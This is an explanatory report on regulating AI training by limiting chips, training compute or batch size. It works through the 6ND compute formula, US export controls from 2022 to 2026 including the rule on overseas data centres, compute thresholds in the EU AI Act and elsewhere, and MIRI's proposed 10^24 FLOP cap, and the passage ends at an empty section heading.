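# Limits on chips, training compute and batch size as ways to regulate AI training

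## What goes into training a large AI model, and which parts of it could be limited?

Training a large AI model means running a learning procedure on an enormous amount of data, using thousands of specialised chips, usually for weeks or months. A government that wants to slow or limit training could restrict the chips developers can obtain, the total computation they use in a training run, or the amount of data they process in each step of the run, which engineers call the batch size. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, so there is already a record of chip rules and their evasion. Some laws also include computation thresholds, mostly to trigger duties such as notifying a regulator. Batch size has so far been mainly a technical matter, and the evidence about limiting it comes from engineering experiments.

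### Parameters, tokens and steps

A language model is a list of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. Llama 3 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion of them. Newer models have overtaken it, but it is a convenient example because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes its training in unusual detail. Such models are trained on text, which software splits into tokens. These are words or pieces of words, and in Meta's case they average about four characters of English.

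Training proceeds in steps. At each step, the model takes in some text and predicts each token from the ones before it. The software measures how wrong the predictions were, then works backwards through the model to calculate, for each parameter, how much a small change would raise or lower the error. These numbers, one per parameter, make up the gradient. The software uses the gradient to adjust all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Each step starts from the model the previous step produced, so steps cannot run in parallel.

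Batch size is the number of tokens in one training step. Meta started with 4 million, then increased it to 8 million almost at once and to 16 million after 2.87 trillion tokens. Starting with smaller batches kept early training stable, and the increases made the rest more efficient. The schedule allowed for 1.2 million steps.

Training steps must run one after another, but the work inside each step can run in parallel. An Nvidia H100, the AI chip that Meta used, has 80 gigabytes of memory, far too little for 405 billion parameters. Meta therefore spread each copy of the model over 128 chips and, in its standard configuration of 16,384 chips, trained 128 copies at once, each on its own slice of the batch. Training copies on separate slices is called data parallelism. Each copy sees different text and computes a different gradient, so the chips have to average the gradients across all copies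 before any copy can update. Without this averaging, the copies would become 128 different models, each trained on a fraction of the data. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) distinguishes the "local" batch on each device from the "global" batch after averaging.

Chips exchange a lot of data during training. Meta's figures imply that a full-size step takes roughly six seconds, and in each step every chip has to combine about 13 gigabytes of gradient values with its counterparts in the other copies of the model (405 billion parameters at four bytes each, divided over 128 chips). Meta's network links ran at 400 gigabits per second, so they could carry that much data in about a quarter of a second. An office connection of one gigabit per second would need more than a minute and a half, and the chips would be idle for most of that time. Meta also found that a single slow chip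 could hold up thousands of others. An interconnect limit would restrict how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Chips behind slow links could still run finished models but would struggle to train a large one together.

A larger batch lets a developer split each training step across more chips. But researchers at OpenAI showed, on tasks from image recognition to video games, that beyond a critical batch size, adding data to each step saves little time and wastes computation.

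### Counting the computation

The unit for all this work is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave an approximation that researchers still use widely:

C = 6ND

In the formula C = 6ND, C is the training compute, the total number of FLOP a developer uses to train the model. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model processes during training. To make a prediction, the chips use each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which takes about 2N FLOP. Computing the gradient takes about twice as many, or 4N, which brings the total to about 6N per token. Since D equals the batch size B multiplied by the number of steps S, the formula can also be written as C = 6NBS.

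Meta reported a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3 405B. Dividing that by 6 × 405 billion gives about 15.6 trillion tokens, or roughly a million steps at 16 million tokens each, which fits the schedule.

The formula is a convention with known gaps. Kaplan and colleagues left out the compute that grows with the length of the text the model reads at once, because it was small for the models they studied. Many newer models have a "mixture of experts" design, which sends each token through only part of the network. For these models, N has to mean the parameters active per token, as in *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of training emissions. The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) counts operations directly instead, because one module of its model runs only once per chunk of text. A rule that used the formula would have to define how to handle such cases.

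Total training compute, C, also does not determine how large a model is. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a tool for modelling AI infrastructure, applies a common rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter. Under that rule, the best use of 10^24 FLOP is to train a model of about 91 billion parameters on 1.8 trillion tokens. Meta used nearly 40 tokens per parameter. Meta also found that at large compute budgets, making a model somewhat larger and training it on less data, or the reverse, changes performance little. A developer with a fixed amount of compute therefore has some room to choose the model's size.

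### From chips to FLOP

FLOP, a total number of operations, is easily confused with FLOP/s, the number performed per second. A training run's total FLOP is the rate of each chip in FLOP/s multiplied by the number of chips and the time they spend on the run. NVIDIA (2024) lists the H100 at 2,000 trillion FLOP/s in the number format common in training, but that figure assumes a shortcut called sparsity. Without it, the peak is half as high, about 10^15 FLOP/s. Real runs fall well short of the peak because chips wait for data and for each other. Meta achieved 38–43% of it, and at 40% an H100 delivers about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

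A thousand such chips deliver 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, so a run of 10^24 FLOP takes them 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. The other rows below use the same calculation.

| Training compute | H100s | Time at 40% use |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 16 | about 5 years |
| 10^24 FLOP | 1,000 | about 29 days |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP (Llama 3 405B) | 16,384 | about 67 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1,000 | about 8 years |
| 10^26 FLOP | 100,000 | about 29 days |

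Chips and time can substitute for each other, but competition limits this more than physics does. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the compute used to train notable models had been doubling roughly every six months. At that pace, the largest runs grow about a thousandfold in five years, so a model that took five years to train on 16 chips would be of little interest by the time it was finished.

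An outsider could estimate C in the same two ways, from the hardware or from the model. A study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, written for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes both methods and notes that complex designs make C harder to estimate.

### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and serving customers

The training described so far is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a fixed body of text. Developers then train the model further with other methods. Reinforcement learning is the important one for models that reason through problems at length. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) describe it as a loop in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*. The model receives a batch of tasks and writes several attempts at each. A checker scores the attempts, for example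 by running the code or comparing the answer with a known one. The software then updates the parameters to make successful attempts more likely, and the updated model writes the next round of attempts.

Writing the attempts in reinforcement learning is inference, which means running a model to produce outputs, and it takes up much of the time. Gholipour and colleagues found in their own tests that it took 49% of an average step, and 58% when the attempts were long. Earlier measurements they collected range from about 70% to over 90%. Writing accounts for a smaller share of the FLOP, which *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) puts at a fifth. For each token, the paper counts 2N for the forward pass that writes it, 2N for another that compares it with a reference model, and the usual 6N for the update. Writing takes a larger share of the time because a model writes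 one token after another, and the chips spend much of that time fetching parameters from memory, as *SortedRL* (2026) explains. Reinforcement learning thus seems to use up chip time faster than FLOP, so a limit on chips may restrict it more than a limit on FLOP would.

Inference for customers runs on the same kind of software, but its outputs go to users and don't change the model's parameters. One running copy of a model needs few chips, perhaps dozens, as Sastry and colleagues estimate, while serving millions of users needs a great many. They cite figures from Google, Amazon and Nvidia that put inference at 60–90% of machine-learning work, although these date from 2019–2021, before chatbots came into mass use. Chips acquired to serve customers can also generate attempts for reinforcement learning, so a rule on training has to specify whether that work counts as training.

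### Where each limit would act

Putting the two ways of counting side by side gives one chain:

chips × FLOP/s per chip × seconds = C = 6 × N × B × S

A limit on chips lowers the rate at which a developer can compute, but not what they compute or for how long. A compute cap limits C, the total computation in a single run, on any hardware, so a company with a very large stock of chips could conduct many runs that each stay within the cap. A limit on batch size restricts only B, the number of tokens processed in each step. A developer could in principle reach the same total compute by taking more steps, but steps have to run one after another. With batches of 1 million tokens instead of 16 million, Llama 3 405B would have needed about 16 million steps, and extra chips would have had less to do in each step.

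A compute cap and a limit on batch size restrict only training. A limit on chips also restricts inference, because a developer with fewer chips can serve fewer users. None of the three controls what people do with a finished model. The argument for intervening during development is that use is hard to police. Sastry and colleagues point out that individual copies of a model run on modest hardware that is hard to locate, and that thieves can copy even a closely guarded model and run it elsewhere.

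### Why compute attracts regulators

Developers also need data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues argue that computing power is the most governable of these inputs, for four reasons. It is detectable, because 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling and networking, and they sit in large buildings that need permits and power lines. It is excludable, because a chip one company holds is unavailable to others, whereas data and algorithms can be copied at almost no cost. They cite the United States' failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up their specifications. Finally, few firms supply it. ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific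 Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, which makes much the same case.

Some caution about the source is warranted because several of its authors worked at OpenAI and many of the mechanisms it covers had received only cursory investigation. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge both points in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the same work, and call suspicion of bias healthy. The argument also applies better to some of the three limits than to others. Chips have all four properties. The FLOP spent on a run can be quantified, but Sastry and colleagues concede that seeing a data centre from outside does not reveal what it computes. Batch size is a number in a configuration file, so it is easy to state, but it has no supplier and cannot be inferred from a building or a chip shipment.

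### Caps and thresholds

A compute cap forbids training runs above a stated number of FLOP, while a compute threshold allows them but imposes duties on the developer. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires developers who train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP to notify the European Commission and evaluate the model. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys the existing regimes and finds that all of them use training compute to trigger obligations and that none attaches an obligation to inference.

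The distinction matters because training compute is a rough guide to danger. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures better than any human but was trained with under 10^23 FLOP, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 took. Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and considers fixed thresholds short-sighted. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk but defend thresholds as a first filter. A regulator can calculate the figure easily, even before training starts, and then use tests of the model's abilities to decide what precautions it needs.

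This is a reasonable defence of thresholds, but it does not apply to caps. A threshold that is too low puts some harmless models through unnecessary paperwork and testing, but a later stage can clear them. A cap at the same number stops developers from making those models. Supporters of a cap need either evidence of a much tighter link between compute and danger than anyone has shown, or a different aim, such as slowing the whole field regardless of what any one model can do.

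## What would a limit on the supply of chips restrict?

A government could limit chips at the factory, at the border, in the data centre, or in the contracts through which customers rent time on them. Different firms and agencies control each point. Since 2022, the United States has issued or drafted rules that affect all four. It has aimed to hold back China and a few other countries, so its experience is better evidence about evasion and enforcement than about the effects of a worldwide limit.

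### Where a government could set the limit

A production quota would cap the number of AI chips that factories make in a year. Few companies would have to obey it, mainly TSMC, the firms that package its chips, and the suppliers of memory and lithography machines. Taiwan has direct authority over TSMC, and the Netherlands over ASML. The United States has indirect authority, because its export rules extend to some foreign goods that depend on American technology.

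No US rule sets a quota on chips. The nearest equivalents control who may order chips and who may buy what is needed to make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which requires chip factories and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced processors are controlled data-centre chips unless they can establish otherwise. In November 2026 BIS removed two ways of rebutting that presumption for designers in China and some other countries, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). An earlier rule, described in Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), added controls on chipmaking equipment and on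 high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor.

These rules let TSMC make the same number of chips for other customers, whereas a quota would lower the total. A quota would therefore be harder to evade by smuggling, since smugglers can move chips between countries but cannot add to the world's stock. It would also affect every buyer, and the governments with authority over the factories would have to accept the lost sales.

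An export licence is permission to ship a particular product to a particular customer. A seller such as Nvidia, AMD or a company that builds servers from their chips must apply to BIS, which grants or refuses the licence. Before November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), sellers needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, or to supply them anywhere in the world to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Licensing doesn't limit the total number of chips, and the government can loosen the rules as well as tighten them. In December 2025 the US government agreed to let China have Nvidia's second-most advanced AI chips, although security requirements then held up the shipments, according to Reuters reporting in The Indian Express' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*.

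A limit on holdings would cap how many chips one site, company or country may have. A government that licenses exports can apply the limit to foreign buyers by refusing sales that exceed it. To apply it to domestic owners, the government would need a law and a record of who holds which chips, because chips can change owners after the first sale. BIS has designed such limits for other countries but has never put one into practice.

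Renting chips is harder to control through export law because the customer never takes possession of them. The data centre's operator decides whom to serve. BIS can pressure an operator abroad because the operator's chips remain subject to US rules and the operator will probably want to buy more.

### New chips and the existing stock

A limit on the supply of new chips would let developers keep using the chips they already have. Suppose a developer owns 16,384 H100s, as many as Meta used in its standard configuration for Llama 3 405B, and can get no more. It could repeat a training run of that model's size about every 67 days for as long as the hardware lasts, but it could not expand its computing capacity. If the largest runs elsewhere kept doubling in size every six months, the pace that Sastry and colleagues reported, they would be sixteen times as large after two years. A supply limit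 therefore has little effect at first on a developer with a large stock of chips, and the most effect on one that was about to expand.

To reduce what developers can already do, a government would have to restrict chips that they have already bought or rented. It can order owners within its territory to switch chips off or hand them over, though it would then face court cases and have to pay compensation. Its options are weaker abroad. BIS said in May 2026 guidance that bona fide data-centre operators who kept to the export rules could continue to use and service their advanced chips, according to Mondaq's *Updates On Export Controls Impacting AI & Advanced Computing* (2026).

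Six months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went further. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires overseas data centres that already supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies to get a licence to continue "or face future export restrictions". The rule covers chips already in use, but the stated penalty is a loss of new supply. That should work on an operator that plans to expand or replace its chips, but it gives BIS much less leverage over one that already has all the chips it needs and does no other business with American suppliers.

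### Why the limit also reaches inference and research

The same chip can train a model, run one for customers or test a new idea on a small scale. A developer with too few chips has to choose which of these to cut. It may protect its flagship training run by either making customers wait or giving up experiments that would have improved the next model. A government that limits chips to stop very large training runs may therefore not stop them.

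The November 2026 rule shows how low such a limit can be set. It applies when a data centre provides access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure BIS uses for chips. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) converts this to 758 H100s, or 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s. BIS calculates TPP by multiplying a chip's peak arithmetic rate by the bit length of the numbers it works with, so that a chip doesn't score higher merely because it uses shorter, less precise numbers.

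At 40% utilization, 758 H100s deliver about 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. At that rate, a training run the size of Llama 3 405B's would take roughly four years, but a run of 10^24 FLOP would take only 38 days. Nobody would train a leading model on so few chips, but they are enough to train a mid-sized model, run a long series of experiments or operate a modest service for customers. The rule therefore covers a company that rents more than 758 H100s for any of these purposes.

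BIS intended this breadth, at least in part. Its text refers to computing power that companies could use for "training or running" advanced models, because a finished model can also help an army or an intelligence service. It made one exception, for commercial recommender systems such as those of online shops and social media companies. To qualify, a data centre has to provide the computing only for that purpose and file a notice with BIS. A regulator could write similar exceptions to spare inference or academic research, but the operator would have to know what its customers compute, which a limit based only on the number of chips doesn't require.

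### The US controls from 2022 to early 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its first controls on advanced AI chips on 7 October 2022, and has described their purpose as restricting China's ability to buy and manufacture advanced chips. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains that BIS changed the test for which chips need a licence a year later, replacing interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with others, with performance density, which is roughly computing performance per unit of chip area. Under a test of interconnect speed, a manufacturer could still sell a chip that had slower links but computed just as fast. The 2023 rules also covered more chipmaking equipment, apparently to match Japanese and Dutch restrictions.

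In January 2025, days before it left office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which came closer than any other US measure to rationing chips worldwide. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) describes three groups of countries. A group led by the United States would have had almost unrestricted access, and arms-embargoed countries would have had none. Dozens of countries in between, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, would have had national caps on total processing performance (TPP). Importers in each of these countries would have had to compete for what remained of its quota. A company with a certificate from the Commerce Department would not have had to compete, and could have imported more than six times the amount otherwise available to its whole country. Small buyers would have had an allowance of 26.9 million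 TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 advanced chips.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but BIS announced that month that it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). Because BIS never enforced it, the caps provide a detailed design for a limit on national holdings but no evidence of how one would perform.

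The Trump administration drafted its own rule in early 2026. According to a document Reuters saw, even installing fewer than 1,000 chips could need a licence. Buyers of up to 100,000 chips would have needed their government to give Washington assurances, and buyers of up to 200,000 might have had to accept visits from US export officials. Above that, the United States considered asking for investment in American data centres or for security guarantees. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule that would mandate investments* gives a slightly different account, in which orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have received quick approval and medium-sized buyers would already have faced inspections.

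The draft would have let a small buyer avoid the licence if the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer used software that prevented them from being linked into a cluster. This form of interconnect limit would have separated training from inference far better than a limit on the number of chips can. But the buyer has the machines and may be able to replace the software, so the limit would have depended heavily on the exporter's monitoring.

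The draft disappeared from the government's regulatory tracking system in March 2026 without explanation. A US official told Reuters that the draft had never got beyond an early stage. BIS never tested the condition against clusters.

### The rule on overseas data centres

Under the rules of October 2023, exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to a third country if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China. The rules did not specify whether this covered renting out the chips' computing power, and many companies concluded that it did not. According to the National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose into the top ten importers of AI chips. In January 2025 Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, roughly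 what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He attributed much of it to ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

BIS published a rule in mid-November 2026 that took effect on 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that share work over a network, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by spreading one run over several linked sites. Unconnected sites may each fall below the threshold, but they would be of little use for a single large run.

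The control depends on what the supplier knows, but BIS has made it difficult for suppliers to plead ignorance. BIS expects the supplier to obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre refuses, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of the forbidden use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt first. A data centre that later starts to serve Chinese companies above the threshold has to obtain its own licence. The control does not cover computing rented from a data centre inside the United States, because nobody has exported those chips.

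The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers chips likely to be diverted. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if their suppliers send monthly reports. BIS also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and other penalties. It formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule as well.

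It is uncertain whether BIS has the power to do all this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that providers of computing capacity fall outside the export rules, because they ship no goods, software or technology to the user. BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority from Congress. It now says that some of these rentals have been unlawful since 2023, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls contestable. BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) includes the unusual detail that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government.

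Operators who were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* (Lin, 2026) reports that BIS, in guidance of 1 December, gave the deadline as 17 February 2027 and said it would review requests case by case. The strictness of the rule will depend largely on those decisions.

### Zhipu, Moonshot and the shortage of chips

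The first indications of such a limit's effect come from two Chinese developers. Reuters spoke to people familiar with both for *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). Moonshot AI trains on rented computing power, most of it abroad. It released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026, and expects the six-month interval to grow to twelve months or more if it loses all overseas access. One person expected its next flagship, Kimi K4, around mid-2027 and said that capacity within China could not make up the shortfall. Moonshot has also reportedly abandoned a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre.

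Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. It missed that date, and the new rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

The case is suggestive, but both companies were also losing access to distillation, the practice of training a model on the answers of a more capable one. OpenAI and Anthropic have been blocking it, and Reuters' sources blamed this for part of the delay at Zhipu and for slower work at Moonshot. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom Lin quotes, expects the loss of distillation to hurt the later stages of training first, and the loss of overseas chips to hurt the large pretraining runs behind new flagship models. GLM-5.5 was late before the chip rule could have had much effect. Most of the delay that people attribute to the rule is still a forecast from unnamed sources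 about a deadline that has not passed.

The rule affected shipments sooner. Within about a week of it taking effect, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop sending servers to the four South-east Asian countries. A licence requirement can therefore stop trade before BIS has refused any applications.

### Smuggling and Chinese substitutes

Critics object that chip controls leak. The rise in South-east Asian imports supports this, but it does not show how much of the leakage was smuggling. Some chips served local customers, some served Chinese companies remotely, and some probably went on to China illegally. Trade figures do not distinguish between these. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that BIS's new rule gives no country-by-country evidence of diversion.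 The rule came during an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of breaking the export rules.

Renting and smuggling are partly alternatives. As long as a Chinese company could rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia, apparently legally, it had less reason to pay a smuggler for them. If BIS blocks such rentals, smuggling will probably become more profitable. Moonshot has also looked for capacity in Europe. The threshold of 12 million TPP applies there too, but most European countries do not face the additional licence requirement on every shipment, so more depends on suppliers and operators checking who their customers are.

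Another objection is that cutting a country off from foreign chips encourages it to make its own. Huawei's Ascend processors are the main Chinese substitute, and Zhipu and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei on systems that use them. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told Lin that Chinese chipmakers still struggle to supply enough capacity for training. He considers 2027 critical for showing whether domestic systems can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers. Several Chinese developers already train on a mixture of Nvidia and domestic hardware, so they have a head start over Moonshot, which now plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

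The United States has also tried to slow this substitution. Its controls on memory and chipmaking equipment limit what Chinese factories can produce, and its rules for foreign factories make it harder for Chinese designers to have chips made elsewhere. In May 2025, BIS warned that using Ascend chips "risks violating" US export rules. Chan expects the restrictions to widen the gap with the leading American models in the near term, but later to leave Chinese industry less dependent on foreign suppliers.

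### The cost to allies, and the case for the controls

The limits also burden countries that nobody accuses of helping China. Industry and allied governments protested against the AI Diffusion Rule, and BIS itself later said that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. The 2026 draft drew similar complaints. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, thought the draft could help prevent diversion, but he called its licence requirements "overly broad" and worried that Washington would use them as leverage over allies. Earlier deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates reportedly required them to invest a dollar in the United States for every dollar they spent on AI infrastructure at home. Tom's Hardware calculates that the same terms in other countries would have doubled buyers' costs.

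Supporters can answer that a leaky limit may still slow a developer down. Moonshot's expectations are good evidence for this, because the company has capable engineers and money to spend on computing but does not expect to replace the chips it rents abroad from domestic sources. However, its record also supports the critics, since it released a major model every six months while the controls on physical shipments were in force by renting chips it could not import. The controls seem to have been most effective where they closed the last convenient alternative, which is also where they give Chinese companies the strongest reason to buy from Huawei.

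A government could therefore use a chip limit to slow training temporarily. How long the effect lasts depends on how quickly substitutes improve, and the first good measure of that will be a leading Chinese model trained entirely on Chinese chips.

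## What would a cap on training compute restrict?

A limit on chips becomes less effective when a developer finds other chips. A cap on training compute would apply whether the developer used Nvidia's processors or Huawei's, and whether it owned or rented them. Nobody has yet observed a cap in operation, but it would depend heavily on which computation regulators count, and they have some experience in deciding that.

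### How a cap would apply to one run

By the formula C = 6ND, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would limit the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens to about 1.7 × 10^23. Llama 3 405B would have reached that limit after roughly 410 billion tokens, which is 2.6% of the text Meta used and less than two days of a 67-day run.

Meta would then have had 16,384 chips free for other work. In the same 67 days, it could have used them to train 38 models at 10^24 FLOP each, serve customers, or test new training methods on small models. Some of the freed chips would probably go to research on how to train more capable models with the same compute, which would weaken the cap over time.

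The authority would need an estimate before the run starts, because it can fine a developer for an illegal model but cannot undo what the developer has learned from making it. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission already expects developers to estimate the total before the large pretraining run, on the grounds that anyone planning one has to set aside chips for it. If the estimate falls below the threshold, developers are expected to keep monitoring. Erben and colleagues, in their study for the Joint Research Centre, think that developers know the figure with enough certainty one to three weeks before pretraining begins, based on limited public information about how companies plan.

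### The numbers in laws and proposals

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 contained the first compute threshold, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Developers had to report to the government on models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, a provisional figure pending technical conditions from the Commerce Secretary. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, knew of no model above 10^26 at the end of 2024, so the general threshold may never have applied to a publicly known model.

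In 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which used the same number and added the condition that training cost more than $100 million. The governor vetoed it.

The EU AI Act's threshold was still 10^25 floating-point operations in July 2026, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. A model above it is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", though its developer may try to persuade the Commission otherwise. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds a lower threshold of 10^23 and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

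The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, has proposed a cap in a draft international agreement and explains the numbers in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. Developers could not train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. For training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, they would have to declare the run, get approval in advance and accept monitoring. People could keep using existing models, including those above the cap, but could not use more than 10^23 FLOP to train them further.

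| Rule or proposal | FLOP | Effect above the number | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Duties: reporting | October 2023 to January 2025 |
| Executive Order 14110, biological sequences | 10^23 | Duties: reporting | October 2023 to January 2025 |
| California Senate Bill 1047 | 10^26, and a cost over $100 million | Duties | Vetoed in 2024 |
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" | 10^25 | Duties: notification, testing, incident reports, security | In force |
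| EU guidelines, "general-purpose" | 10^23 | Duties: mainly documentation and copyright | Non-binding guidance on a law in force |
| MIRI, lower level | 10^22 | Duties: declaration, prior approval, monitoring | Proposal |
| MIRI, further training of existing models | 10^23 | Forbids | Proposal |
| MIRI, main limit | 10^24 | Forbids | Proposal |

### Where recent models fall on this scale

Most developers of leading models do not publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. MIRI estimates that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Both models are above MIRI's proposed limit and below the EU threshold. Llama 3 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is above the EU threshold as well.

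The research group Epoch AI keeps a database of estimates of how much compute models were trained with. Pistillo and Villalobos found around 20 models above 10^25 FLOP in it at the end of 2024. By mid-2025, Epoch had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack. Bertuzzi (2026), a journalist at MLex, wrote in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP within months.

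The largest runs of 2026 probably use far more compute than Llama 3 405B did. If training compute kept growing four- to fivefold a year, the rate Erben and colleagues report for 2018 to 2024, a run as ambitious for its time as Llama 3 405B would use between 6 × 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP two years later. This projection suggests that MIRI's limit is several hundred times lower than the compute used in the largest current runs.

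European experts and governments have pressed for a threshold above 10^25. Erben and colleagues recommend 10^26 because they think the current threshold covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. MLex reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law but had not done so by July 2026.

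Erben and colleagues want to use the threshold to select the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny, so it makes sense to raise it as models grow. A cap raised in the same way would hardly restrict anyone.

### Why MIRI chose 10^24

MIRI would prefer to limit what models can do, but developers learn what a model can do only after training it, and MIRI fears that by then it may be too late to contain a dangerous one. It therefore wants a compute cap that an authority can apply before training, though it concedes that nobody knows the right number. Scaling laws, the formulas that relate training compute to a model's errors in predicting text, don't provide that number, because an error rate doesn't indicate whether a model can design a weapon or do AI research. The formulas also assume that training methods and data quality stay fixed, and both are improving quickly.

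MIRI responds to this uncertainty by setting the cap low. It thinks leading models may already be close to some dangerous abilities, and notes that AI companies say they can no longer rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons. It also expects an agreement to take one or two years to come into effect. It cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year, so after two years a run of 10^24 FLOP could match a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP today.

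The lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP is meant to be high enough that hobbyists do not cross it by accident. Monitored runs above it could use only training methods that existed before the agreement. MIRI describes the result as gambling both that nobody can build a superintelligence with the old methods and 10^24 FLOP, and that nobody can build one with secretly developed methods and 10^22 FLOP.

Ease of detection had little influence on the thresholds. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s, the smallest group of chips it would monitor, would need 730 days at full rated speed to reach 10^24 FLOP. At 40% use, they would need about five years to reach 10^24 but only 18 days to reach 10^22, so a small hidden cluster could break the lower rule far more easily than the upper one.

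The case for a safety margin seems sound if one shares MIRI's view of the danger, but it doesn't determine how large the margin should be. The same reasoning could support a cap of 10^23 or 10^25 FLOP, and MIRI says it is not tied to its figures. Oddly, anyone could keep using gpt-oss-120B, which is already available to download, but nobody could train a new model with the same amount of compute, even though MIRI does not consider today's models dangerous in the relevant sense.

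### Two older designs

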